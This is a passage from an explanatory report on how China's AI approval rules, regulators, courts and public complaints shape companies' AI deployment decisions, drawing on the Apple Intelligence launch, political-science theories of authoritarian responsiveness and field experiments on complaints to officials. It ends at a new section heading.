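# How public backlash and courts shape AI deployment decisions inside China

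## How an AI product reaches the public in China, and who can stop it

Companies in China that want to offer artificial intelligence (AI) to the general public must first satisfy a regulator, and they stay under its supervision afterwards. The regulator is usually the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people publish online. Companies face pressure from outside the regulator too. Users complain on social media, journalists take up some of the complaints, and people whose voice or face a company has copied have begun to win damages in court. Any of these pressures may affect a deployment decision, meaning a company's choice to release, delay, change, restrict or withdraw an AI product or feature. It is hard to work out which pressure led to a decision, because they tend to come at about the same time. For example, a complaint may spread, an official may call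 the company in, and the company may release a new version of the app, all in the same week.

### Before launch

A company can build a model and use it internally without going to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its duties begin when it offers a service to the public in mainland China. The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other bodies, including the industry ministry, the police ministry and the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA). Generative AI here means systems that produce text, images, sound or video. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, notes that research and purely internal use fall outside these measures, although some research has needed an ethics review since March 2026.

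Most companies start with an algorithm filing, an online form introduced by March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The company gives its name, the type of algorithm, what the service does and its own assessment of the risks. Companies had ten working days after launch to submit the form, so the drafters evidently intended a register rather than a permit. The requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", terms broad enough to cover any chatbot open to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise, found this step largely a formality, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

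The generative-AI filing takes much more work. The provider carries out a security assessment and submits the report with the user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or contractors working for them, can question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they question it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail the process, only repeat it, and that some repeat it for a long time.

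The criteria for an acceptable answer are partly public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased output and leaked personal data, are concerns in other countries too, while others involve how a chatbot talks about China's political system and history. Companies had to draw at least 1,000 questions from their test bank and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit kept companies from passing with a chatbot that refused every question about China. A full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has covered the same subject since 1 November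 2025.

A company that plugs someone else's filed model into its own app faces a simpler requirement, which is to register the app with the local cyberspace office. Either way, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. It must also label AI-made content visibly and in the file's metadata. According to 解 and colleagues, app stores must check that an app has a labelling function before listing it. Makers of AI companions must submit a further security assessment to the CAC under the Companion Measures, the interim rules on human-like AI that took effect in July 2026.

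Scholars have disagreed over whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese technology regulation, reported that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that officials had turned registration into licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for products open to the public. But the interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers contradicted one another on basic points such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process. The general outline is still accurate, since Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still tell clients to expect both filings.

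The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC publishes only the products that get through, so outsiders cannot tell how many it holds back.

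### Apple's two-year wait

Apple's wait to launch Apple Intelligence in China was public. Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on the iPhone, for tasks such as translating calls or rewriting messages. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it in the United States that October and in the European Union in April 2025. Apple needed a local partner in China because the Google and OpenAI models it uses elsewhere are not available there, and in February 2025 it made a deal with Alibaba to use the Qwen model.

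On 31 March 2026, Apple Intelligence features appeared on some Chinese iPhones. Apple withdrew them about three hours later and told Chinese media that launch timing depended on regulatory approval, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026). The released version relied on a Google image search that China blocks. In The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, the Shanghai lawyer You Yunting warned that officials could treat even this short release as an unapproved service and penalise Apple.

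The CAC approved Apple's on-phone AI service on 15 July, when it published the filings of seven such services, as 张 (2026), in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, reported for state television. Phones also need a network access licence from the industry ministry, and the licence for Apple's folding iPhone did not include the models' filing numbers until it was renewed on 29 September, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those are a date, Apple had applied by then, thirteen months before the CAC announced the result. The July approval was for phones, and Apple completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A trial for developers began on 4 November. Apple promised public access in December,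 without the latest upgrade of its assistant Siri, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026).

### After launch

The CAC can order a company to correct a fault, stop taking new users or suspend a service. It also runs periodic clean-up campaigns. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

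Other agencies have different powers. The industry ministry licenses telecoms services and devices, and its provincial counterparts publish the names of apps that infringe users' rights. The NRTA regulates broadcasting and online video, including short dramas watched on phones in episodes of a minute or two, so both it and the CAC oversee AI-generated actors. The State Administration for Market Regulation (the market regulator) handles false advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights. In February 2026 it publicised five cases of unfair competition involving AI. The February issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists these cases and a notice from Jiangsu's telecoms regulator naming offending apps.

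Regulators often use a summons (*yuetan*), which stops short of a formal penalty. Officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and demand a correction. The Cybersecurity Law provides for these meetings, which are much quicker than building a case for a fine. Some of their force comes from publicity, because once the regulator announces a summons, customers, investors and other agencies know the company is in trouble. If the regulator keeps the meeting quiet, outsiders see only that the product changed, and they may attribute the change to an online outcry when an official had asked for it.

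### What a person with a grievance can do

Many people who find their face in an AI advertisement start by posting about it. They can also complain to the company, which must run a complaints channel, or to the state. The CAC takes reports of harmful content through its 12377 hotline and website, city governments run a general hotline at 12345, and the market regulator takes consumer complaints at 12315. The person can also sue or go to a journalist. Chinese newspapers and state television expose companies, most famously in the consumer-rights programme that the state broadcaster CCTV airs every 15 March.

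People in China cannot easily organise. A campaign group has to register with the authorities and usually needs an official sponsor. A demonstration needs a permit, which the police seldom give. In consumer cases, only bodies designated by law, chiefly prosecutors and the official consumer associations, can sue on behalf of the public. Censors delete posts that look like the beginning of a protest, and platforms take down news reports when told to or when they expect to be told. Public pressure on a Chinese company therefore mostly consists of many individuals complaining at once, with no organisation to continue after news coverage fades. The deletions also leave the record of complaints incomplete, so a lack of visible anger about a product may not mean that nobody minded.

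### The courts and the Party

Many lawsuits over AI go to one of three internet courts, which opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. These state courts specialise in disputes that arise online, and they conduct most of each case online, from filing evidence to the hearing. They try cases at first instance, and the loser can appeal to a higher court, whose decision is normally final.

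A Chinese court judgment binds only the parties. If the Beijing Internet Court rules that a cloned voice infringed someone's rights, a judge in Chengdu can still decide a similar case differently. The Supreme People's Court steers judges toward consistent rulings in several ways. Its judicial interpretations bind all lower courts. It selects "guiding cases", which judges must take into account in similar disputes, and publicises non-binding "typical cases" to show how it would like disputes to be decided. It also issues policy guidance, such as the 24 articles on AI disputes of September 2026. A successful lawsuit therefore obliges only the company that was sued to stop and pay, and whether its competitors change anything depends on how their lawyers expect the next judge to rule.

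The Communist Party has authority over both courts and regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state regulator, is the same organisation as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it prints both names at the foot of its notices. Party committees in effect choose the heads of courts, and Party political-legal committees coordinate the work of judges, police and prosecutors. The constitution protects courts from interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, but does not mention interference by the Party.

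When a voice actor sues an app maker, the judge applies the Civil Code, and most such cases are probably too small for senior officials to care about the result. But Chinese courts cannot annul the CAC's rules, and if the leadership decides to be more lenient or stricter with the AI industry, it will tell both judges and regulators.

### When a pressure counts as a constraint

A constraint is a pressure that makes a company decide differently from how it otherwise would have. Plenty of pressure falls short of that. A company can sit through a week of abuse online, apologise and carry on, or it can announce under fire a change it had planned months before. Five questions help to sort these cases:

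1. What did the company change? An apology leaves the product as it was.
2. How soon did it act? A fix within days of an outcry is easier to tie to the outcry than one that comes with the next major version.
3. Who had acted before it? If a regulator had already summoned the company, public anger may have worked only through the regulator, or may not have mattered.
4. Did the change last once attention had moved elsewhere?
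5. What would probably have happened otherwise? Useful comparisons are rivals who faced no complaint and the same company's conduct in another country.

The conclusion depends most on the last question, which usually has the thinnest evidence. The test also misses a real constraint: a company may drop an idea early because it expects the CAC to refuse it or the public to hate it, which leaves nothing to date or compare.

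In March 2026, Apple withdrew its AI features in China within about three hours. This is weak evidence of the approval requirement's force, because Apple called the release a fault, and a company that finds an unannounced product on its customers' phones would probably remove it in any country. The long wait before the release is better evidence. Europeans had the features in April 2025, and the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman, cited by The Next Web, said that the Chinese version had been technically ready for months and was stuck in the approval process. Chinese phone makers were meanwhile adding AI features of their own. Apple's search for a partner caused some of the delay, and it is hard to tell how much of the time after February 2025 went to engineering and how much to waiting for approval. Still, the approval requirement kept a finished product off the market for months, and neither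 a lawsuit nor a public outcry played any visible part in that.

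## Why a government without competitive elections answers complaints: the theories

Chinese officials act on some public complaints, though they have no obvious need to. They never face a competitive election, they can often delete a complaint more easily than they can fix its cause, and their government can keep Apple's finished software off the market for months. Political scientists call this readiness to act on complaints authoritarian responsiveness, and their explanations for it lead to quite different expectations about AI.

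Most of the research behind these theories is about citizens and local officials, but a complaint about an AI app also involves a company. The state has to pay villagers who complain about a land seizure or punish one of its own people, whereas officials can satisfy a singer who complains about a cloned voice at the company's expense.

### Fear of protest

The first explanation is that officials give way because they fear collective action. It rests on three premises: people who share a grievance may protest together, a protest hurts the officials in charge, and conceding early is easier than containing a crowd. On the second premise, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, mention that protests damage officials' chances of promotion and interfere with governing (or with making money on the side). If all three premises hold, officials will concede before people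 gather, and will concede most to those who seem most likely to gather.

China's treatment of workers in state enterprises fits this theory well. Between 1998 and 2003 the enterprises laid off nearly 30 million people, many of whom lived near each other in factory housing and believed the state had promised to look after them for life. Over the same period the government built up pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance, and private employers' contributions paid for much of these programs.

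A large number of victims puts pressure on the government only if they can find one another. Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a single forbidden answer threatens the Party's control much less than a viral post does. The same is probably true of harm, because a person manipulated by a companion app can't know who else was unless another victim posts about it.

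Fear of protest also gives officials a reason to act against the people complaining. They can meet the demand and still silence whoever was organising. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found a pattern of deleted posts consistent with this.

### Oversight from above

A second explanation is that officials deal with complaints so that their superiors don't hear about them. Officials in China owe their careers to superiors who cannot see most of what they do. Citizens can see some of it, and a complaint to a superior can make an official look incompetent or negligent. Chen and colleagues call this the threat of "tattling". In their experiment on county governments, both this threat and a hint of collective action raised the response rate.

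For AI, the subordinate could be a local cyberspace office that let a faulty app through, or the company itself, which has to stay on good terms with the CAC. Either may find it easier to bury a complaint than to resolve it. Hotlines have this weakness because a complaint can go to the office that made the mistake.

### Lorentzen's model of censorship

That weakness may help to explain why rulers tolerate some public criticism. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen worked out the reasoning in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), and an earlier version, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), contains the full mathematics. Journalists uncover misconduct that internal inspections miss, which helps the central government control local officials. But unhappy people also learn from each exposé that others are unhappy too, which the ruler wants to avoid.

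The model has a central government and a great many communities, each with one official. It runs in this order:

1. The government sets the officials' pay, a limit on how much bad news journalists may publish, and a punishment for any official whose community appears in that news.
2. Some officials get a chance to steal, and decide whether to take it.
3. Each community does well or badly. National conditions affect the odds, and so does the honesty of the local official. Nobody can observe the national picture directly.
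4. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly, one after another, until they reach the limit and the censors stop them.
5. The government punishes the officials in the reports.
6. Each unhappy community decides whether to revolt. Revolt means giving up what it has, and succeeds more often the more communities join.

Punishment deters officials from stealing if *p* × *s* × *b* is at least as large as *g*. In this formula, *p* is the punishment, *s* is the chance that a corrupt official's community gets into the news, *b* is the proportion by which honesty cuts the risk of a bad result, and *g* is what the official gains by stealing. More reporting raises *s*, so the government can manage with a smaller *p*. Lorentzen assumes that punishments become disproportionately harder for the government to impose as they get more severe. The government would therefore rather punish many officials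 mildly than a few harshly, and if nothing else mattered, even a dictator would want a free press.

Suppose, for example, that unhappy communities would revolt if they thought 80% of communities were unhappy. While reporting stays under the limit, readers learn the true figure. Once the censors step in, readers know only that the figure is at or above the limit. A limit of 79% wouldn't prevent a revolt, because readers would guess a figure between 79% and 100%. If every figure above the limit seems equally likely, the limit has to be below 60%, because at 60% the readers' average estimate would be 80%. Lorentzen proves that where a safe limit exists, it is always lower than the level of discontent that would cause a revolt if people knew about it. The drawback is that censorship hides the true figure from the government too.

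The ruler ends up with four options:

- **Full media freedom** keeps officials honest at the lowest cost, but brings a revolt whenever times are bad enough.
- **Loose censorship** allows reporting up to the safe limit, so officials stay honest and nobody revolts.
- **Tight censorship** also prevents revolt, but the government lets officials steal.
- **A blackout** is what remains when people expect so much discontent that even silence fails to reassure them.

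The government does better with loose censorship than with tight censorship when *f* × (*K* − *g*) is larger than *C*. Here *f* is how often officials get a chance to steal, *K* is the damage each theft does to the government, *g* is the government's offsetting gain because officials who can steal will work for lower pay, and *C* is the cost of keeping officials honest through the press. Lorentzen thinks China's market reforms raised *f* sharply by giving local officials land, companies and budgets to steal from, and that the Party loosened press censorship in the 1990s partly for this reason.

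Lorentzen's evidence is mostly about newspapers and television in the 2000s. In 2007, for example, a television journalist exposed forced labour at brick kilns in Shanxi, and the Central Propaganda Department let others follow the story for a while before telling them to stop. One editor told Lorentzen that the department stops such coverage because later articles move on from the facts to the causes. That fits the model, although a department that was just slow to react would have produced much the same pattern. The model also depends on censors having very fine control and on journalists sticking to local failings rather than national policy.

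The internet makes such control harder. Lorentzen extends the model and finds that a government may allow less press freedom when more information comes from sources it cannot control. *Social Media and Press Freedom* goes further, arguing that once small voices can reach a wide audience, a ruler can no longer contain bad news and must either give up control or suppress all criticism. Chinese censors still delete selectively, which suggests that they think containment works.

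### Favours for loyal supporters

Another theory is that autocrats survive by holding together a coalition of supporters, so officials would be expected to look after insiders first. The obvious insiders in China are Communist Party members, but Chen and colleagues found that claiming long and loyal membership did not help people who asked county governments for assistance.

With AI, the companies may be the more important insiders. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) describes how members of the political elite own stakes in Chinese technology firms and people move between government and business, which gives the firms allies to lobby for them. Such lobbying would work against the person complaining.

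In Singer and Sheehan's account of the 2023 rules on generative AI, the government responded to experts and companies, and ordinary users played no part. The CAC's April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data and everything their models produced were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published criticisms, Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, and the final version in July included many of the suggested changes.

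### Zhang's cycle of leniency and crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang addresses timing, which the four explanations so far barely cover. In the 2022 article, her book *High Wire* (2024) and later papers on AI, she argues that Chinese technology policy swings between leniency and crackdown because of how information reaches top leaders.

The leaders hold the power but are generalists, so they depend on specialised agencies to tell them what is going wrong. While the leaders are promoting an industry, an agency has little to gain from reporting problems or enforcing rules strictly. Companies lobby to keep regulation lenient. Consumers mostly lose sums too small to justify a formal complaint, and censorship suppresses many other complaints, so in Zhang's phrase the public must "yelp to be heard". Problems build up until the leaders see a crisis and mobilise every agency at once. The agencies compete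 with one another for authority and courts rarely check them, so they tend to go too far. The leaders eventually ease off because of the damage to business confidence.

Angela Huyue Zhang's main example is the crackdown on internet companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant, attacked China's financial regulation in a speech. Regulators halted Ant's share sale 48 hours before it was due. They later fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion, and in July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, she said that the crackdown had brought few benefits, if any, and seemed to have strengthened already dominant companies.

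This case is hard to explain if public complaint drives Chinese policy. Merchants, couriers and consumers had been unhappy for years, but a billionaire's speech set off the crackdown. Zhang argues that the speech forced regulators to report problems they had been keeping to themselves. Public grievances may therefore have determined which problems the agencies pursued, but not when they acted.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) expected a long lenient phase, because the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports make it still more reluctant to hold them back, and harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy had not yet threatened stability. She worried that leaders would learn about serious harm only when it was very hard to reverse. That looks less likely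 now, because at least some senior people are worrying before a disaster, which did not happen with the internet platforms. According to Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 calling for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI.

### The rival view: leaders follow their own aims

Singer and Sheehan explain the same swings by how strong the leaders believe Chinese technology to be and how well the economy is doing, and give the public little role. In their account, when leaders feel behind, they loosen controls to help companies catch up, and when they feel strong, they tighten them.

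| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in fields such as facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the launch of ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, but with a weak economy | Undecided when they wrote |

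Public anger plays some part in this account. Singer and Sheehan write that the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 made economic recovery more urgent. A stronger version of the view, which goes beyond what they claim, is that anger only gives officials an occasion to announce a measure they already had ready. When a scandal breaks, they present the measure as an answer to the public.

This argument has some merit, and Zhang herself observes that the crackdown on platforms gave the government leverage to push companies towards advanced technology, which it wanted anyway. But if tightening proves that leaders feel confident and loosening proves that they feel weak, no policy could contradict the argument, so testing it requires separate evidence of their confidence. Recent documents do not settle the matter, because they call for both control and growth. China Money Network's *Divergent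 Paths* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance calling for risk monitoring and emergency response for AI as well as its widespread use in industry. The leaders' aims may also well shape a national law, but they can hardly determine whether a particular app takes down an actor's voice.

### What each theory predicts for AI

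None of these theories was built for AI products, so the predictions below take some extrapolation.

| Explanation | Harms that draw a response | Who bears it | Speed and duration | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of protest | Harm to large groups who can organise | Companies concede; censors silence the organisers | Fast, before people gather; lasts while they could regroup | Officials impose costly changes for scattered users who could never organise |
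| Oversight from above | Breaches of rules that superiors care about | The company, and the office that missed the fault | Fast once superiors can see it; fades when they stop checking | Local offices respond just as well to complaints that no superior will ever see |
| Information | Faults of particular companies | The company first, then critics once complaints pile up or turn to national policy | Early; the penalty stands but coverage stops | Censors block even the first reports about a minor company in calm times |
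| Loyal supporters | Harm to insiders, including favoured companies | Outsiders, including a favoured company's critics | Fast for insiders; lasts as long as their connections | Unconnected users win against favoured companies as often as insiders do |
| Zhang's cycle | Almost any harm, once it looks like a crisis | Critics at first, then the whole industry | Slow, then sudden; eases when growth takes priority | Agencies keep making small, early corrections while leaders promote AI |
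| Leaders' own aims | Harms that get in the way of existing plans | Whoever is in the way | Follows the leaders' timetable; lasts until they think again | Leaders accept a real cost to the industry after an outcry, at a time when they fear falling behind |

The theories predict quite different responses to voice cloning and mass job losses. The victims of voice cloning are few and scattered, and each can point to a particular company. A government worried only about protest would mostly ignore them, while one that uses complaints to find offenders would help. The predictions reverse for mass job losses. Workers who lose their jobs together can organise, so a government worried about protest would offer them something. But reports of layoffs across the country also reveal how the whole economy is doing, and under Lorentzen's theory, censors would cut off such news early.

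A blog post from the University of Cologne explains that the Companion Measures of April 2026 treat emotional dependence on AI companions as a risk in its own right. Fear of protest does not explain this very well, because users suffer from dependence in private and are unlikely to protest about it. It would be a better explanation if officials had parents in mind, since parents are numerous and find one another more easily.

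The CAC's campaigns against AI abuses partly contradict Zhang's theory and partly support it. The four-month campaign announced in 2026 was the second in two years, according to MLex. The regulator is acting every year, while the leadership is still promoting AI, rather than waiting for a crisis. But each campaign has an end date, so companies can relax afterwards, much as they do in her longer cycle.

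Dates are the best test of the view that public anger only gives officials an occasion to do what they already wanted. If officials had drafted a rule before the scandal broke, the scandal can at most have sped it up or changed its details. If the drafting began afterwards, and the rule goes against what leaders had said they wanted, public anger probably helped cause it.

All six explanations also leave out pressure from customers. A chatbot maker may fix an unpopular feature because users are leaving for a rival, without considering the CAC at all. Complaints from people who never used the product are a better test of the explanations. A voice actor whose voice an app has copied has no subscription to cancel, so if the company gives in to the actor's complaint, it is more likely to be worried about a regulator, a court or its reputation.

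## Field experiments on when Chinese officials and firms respond

Political scientists and economists have tested some of these theories by complaining to Chinese officials. They send the same complaint to hundreds or thousands of offices, randomly vary a sentence or the channel, and compare the responses. Randomizing should even out differences between the offices. None of the experiments below involved AI. The closest one studied factories that broke pollution limits, and the researchers used sensor readings to check whether complaints changed what the factories did.

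### A welfare request to 2,103 counties

Chen and colleagues posed as an unemployed man writing to his county government. He and his wife could find no work, his mother was ill and his son had school fees to pay, but the neighbourhood committee had told him he did not qualify for *dibao*, China's minimum-income benefit. Could the county help? Some counties received only this. Others received it with one of three additions:

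- People around him had the same problem, and if the county couldn't help, they would work out what they could do together.
- He would have to report the matter to higher officials.
- He was a long-standing Party member who had always followed the Party's leadership.

The team posted the requests on county governments' web forums for questions and complaints, and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. The response rates date from May 2014, according to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*.

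| Version of the request | Replies, as a share of all 2,869 counties | Replies, as a share of the 2,103 counties reached | Public replies, as a share of the counties reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 31% | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to report to superiors | 30% | 40% | 26% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 26% | 36% | 25% |

The first two columns count the same replies but divide them by different numbers of counties. The team could find no forum for 642 counties, and technical faults stopped it from posting in another 124. The plain request drew 166 replies, which is 23% of all 717 counties in that group and 32% of the 519 where the post went through. The 32% is the "one-third" in the paper's abstract. The 23% is a fair guide to how often this route works for a citizen somewhere in China, but the 32% is a better test of officials' motives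 because it excludes counties where officials never received the request.

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 7.7 percentage points across all counties, or 10.1 points where the post went through. Either way, that is about a third more replies. The threat to report added 6.8 or 8.3 points, a rise of between a quarter and 30%. Party loyalty added 3.3 or 4 points, which is small enough to be chance. The gap between the two threats is also within the range of chance, so the experiment doesn't show that officials fear crowds more than they fear their superiors. (In the plan they registered beforehand, Chen and colleagues had predicted that the threat to report would work best.)

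These effects add to a fairly high base rate of replies. About three in four of the counties that answered the collective-action version would have answered the plain request too. Claiming loyalty did bring more replies in counties with active forums, an exception that matters for the theory that officials favour insiders.

Officials were more likely to make their replies public when the man hinted at collective action. Anyone visiting the forum could read 76% of those replies, against 66% of replies to the plain request and 64% of replies to the threat to report. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer is the easiest way to reach a group of people with the same grievance, whereas an official worried about one man complaining to his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly. The explanation is plausible, but the team had not predicted the pattern before seeing the data. After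 adjusting for differences between counties, they found that the threat to report also raised the number of public replies.

Replies also varied in how useful they were. Across all counties, 13% of plain requests got detailed information about how to apply, and the hint of collective action raised that to 19%. The threat to report raised it to 17%, but also produced more unhelpful replies, such as one saying that the man had not given his address.

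These results measure only what officials wrote, because the man didn't exist and couldn't receive a benefit. Real complaints sometimes bring more than a reply. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals in which 55% of people who had complained or made suggestions to local government said it had helped them with their problem.

Jinwen Wu, a research fellow at Stanford working under one of the original authors, later reran the analysis on the same data and got almost identical estimates. That confirms the calculations, but it can't show whether county officials would react the same way today.

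### Letters with no threat in them

Fear of protest and of superiors explains the extra replies, but it explains less well why a third of counties answered a man who made no threats.

For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to the "Mayor's Mailbox" of China's prefectures, the level of government above the county, in five rounds between July 2012 and August 2013. The letters asked about everyday matters such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes, and their supposed writers included an unemployed person, a migrant worker, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur. Officials sent useful information in 43% of cases. Migrant workers and graduates received it at similar rates, 46% and 45%, which counts against the idea that the mailboxes exist to please the better-off.

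The 43% response rate falls between two results from democracies in similar studies that Distelhorst and Hou collected. In those studies, 52% of members of the US Congress answered a question about immigration, and 33% of Italian local bureaucrats answered questions about policy. The rates are hard to compare because the questions differed, and because a Chinese prefecture has nearly four million people on average and a large staff, while a legislator has a small office.

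Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, made a cleaner comparison by sending the same letter to about 2,000 local governments in each country in 2017 and 2018. The writer wanted to open a factory and asked whom to contact. Within 90 days, 36% of Chinese, 37% of German and 22% of American governments had replied. The Chinese sample consisted of counties, so the result also suggests that counties were still responding at roughly the 32% rate that Chen and colleagues had found earlier, although the request was different.

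Distelhorst and Hou think local governments answer harmless letters to learn what is going wrong. People will stop writing if nobody replies, so officials have to provide decent service to keep the information coming. They found better service in prefectures with less farming and more recorded labour protests. In their most demanding standard model, a doubling of protests was associated with a reply rate roughly four or five percentage points higher, while local government revenue made no difference after controlling for the other factors. This part of the study is observational, and prefectures with many protests differ in other ways from those with few. Fear could also explain the link with protest at least as well as a need for information.

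Köhler and colleagues did vary their letters at random, and found that Chinese governments were 9% more likely to answer when the proposed factory would make construction materials than when it would recycle waste. German and American governments showed no such preference. But in China, replies to the recycling proposal rose by 5% shortly before the five-yearly round of political appointments, when mayors were up for promotion and national leaders were talking about the environment. Replies about construction materials did not change. Local staff seem to have favoured growth in normal times and the leaders' stated priorities when careers were at stake. The effects are modest, but a local office that handles complaints about an AI company also has to weigh growth and the leaders' priorities.

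### Complaints about factories

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints change how companies behave, whereas the evidence above concerns whether officials reply.

China's environment ministry requires its largest industrial polluters, 24,620 plants at the start of 2020, to run sensors that report their emissions every hour. Provincial websites publish the readings beside the legal limits, so regulators and the public can see at once when a plant exceeds them. Even so, a third of the plants broke a limit at some point in 2019. Before fining a plant, the local environment bureau must visit to confirm the violation, and for a heavy penalty it must also issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again. Officials told the researchers that local politicians informally asked them not to harm production or jobs, and that unrest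 over pollution could end a career.

The researchers divided the plants at random and left one seventh alone. For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately whenever a plant broke a limit, through the ministry's website or hotline, by direct message to the bureau on the social network Weibo, or by phoning the plant. For the remaining seventh, the volunteer complained in a public Weibo post that tagged the bureau. The content was much the same in every channel. From 6 May to 31 December 2020, volunteers from three environmental groups filed 2,941 complaints about violations that graduate students had first checked by hand.

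Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94% of days. Private complaints cut this by 0.23 percentage points, or 24%. Public complaints cut it by 62%, to about 0.36% of days. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%, and chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on both measures were small and could have been due to chance. These averages include plants that never broke a limit during the experiment and so never received a complaint.

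The experiment produced hardly any public outrage, with an ordinary post averaging 0.66 likes and shares, so the result doesn't prove that outrage works. The bureau saw a specific, accurate accusation in a place where other people could read it.

Drawing more attention to the posts did make bureaus more responsive. For half the posts, the team paid a marketing company to add likes and shares, bringing the average to about 10.6. The chance of a reply from the bureau rose by about six percentage points from 15.5%, replies became twice as long, and bureaus were over 60% more likely to document an inspection of the plant. Ten likes is very few on Chinese social media, so officials seem to have been reacting to very early signs of public interest. The team argues that a public complaint shifts a regulator's attention from growth to the risk of unrest. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of a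 five-year term, when promotion is closer, were also more responsive to public complaints.

Buntaine and colleagues checked several other explanations. They found no sign that plants had tampered with their sensors, and the posts did not prompt other citizens to complain. Companies that sell finished goods, and so might worry more about their image, reacted no more strongly than makers of intermediate goods.

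Private complaints worked about equally well whether they went to the regulator or to the plant. This suggests that companies don't change only when regulators intervene, since a company that fixes a fault after a phone call has acted before an inspector arrives, though it may have expected one.

In half of the private Weibo messages, the volunteer threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government. The threat made no measurable difference to the bureau's efforts, which seems to contradict the welfare experiment, where a similar threat raised county governments' reply rate by a quarter or more. Buntaine and colleagues point out that the ministry can already see every complaint made through its website and hotline. That explanation is incomplete, because these threats went through Weibo. But the ministry can also see the emissions readings, so a bureau could hide little from it,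 whereas a county can more easily hide that it wrongly turned away a poor family. If this reading is right, a threat to go higher helps most when superiors cannot otherwise see the fault.

The effect of public complaints also depended on compliance being cheap. The researchers joined some inspections and found that nearly all the large plants they visited already owned the equipment they needed, but managers sometimes switched it off to save energy. When public complaints made plants comply, many cut their emissions to below 40% of the legal limit, which is consistent with turning existing equipment back on. Plants that had to buy and install equipment might have held out longer.

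The gains at plants that drew complaints did not come from regulators neglecting other plants. The researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some prefectures and 70% in others. Plants that nobody complained about did about equally well in both, with no clear improvement where there were more complaints. Among plants in the complaint groups, violations were about 20% less common in the 95% prefectures, though the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the original effect came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment, which suggests that complaints mainly corrected known offenders.

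### Outside groups that rate governments and companies

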